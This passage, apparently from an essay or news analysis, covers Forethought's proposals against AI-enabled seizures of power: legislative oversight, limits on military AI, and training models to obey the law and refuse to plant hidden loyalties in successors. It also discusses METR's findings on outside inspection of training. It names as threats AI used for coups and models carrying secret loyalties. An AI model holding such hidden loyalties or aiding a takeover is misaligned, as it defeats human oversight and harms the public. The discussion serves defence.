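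Forethought partly agrees with both sides. It expects AI to remove rulers' need for other people's cooperation, which has limited them until now, but it thinks countermeasures could make the risk very low if work on them starts early enough. Some of the measures it proposes are ordinary, such as stronger oversight by legislatures and a ban on any one person commanding enough military AI to stage a coup. Others would train AI models to obey the law and refuse requests to hide loyalties in their successors.

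This seems the right way to adapt the old arrangements, but refusal would then depend on a few training decisions made inside the laboratories rather than on the separate consciences of thousands of people. Whoever controls those decisions could train the AI not to refuse, so outsiders would have to inspect the training. METR's experience suggests that they will need a legal right to do so.

There is still some time to create one. METR reported in November that AI could not yet contribute very significantly on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers saw "signs of life". Executives therefore still need human engineers, who can refuse to help or can alert somebody outside the company.
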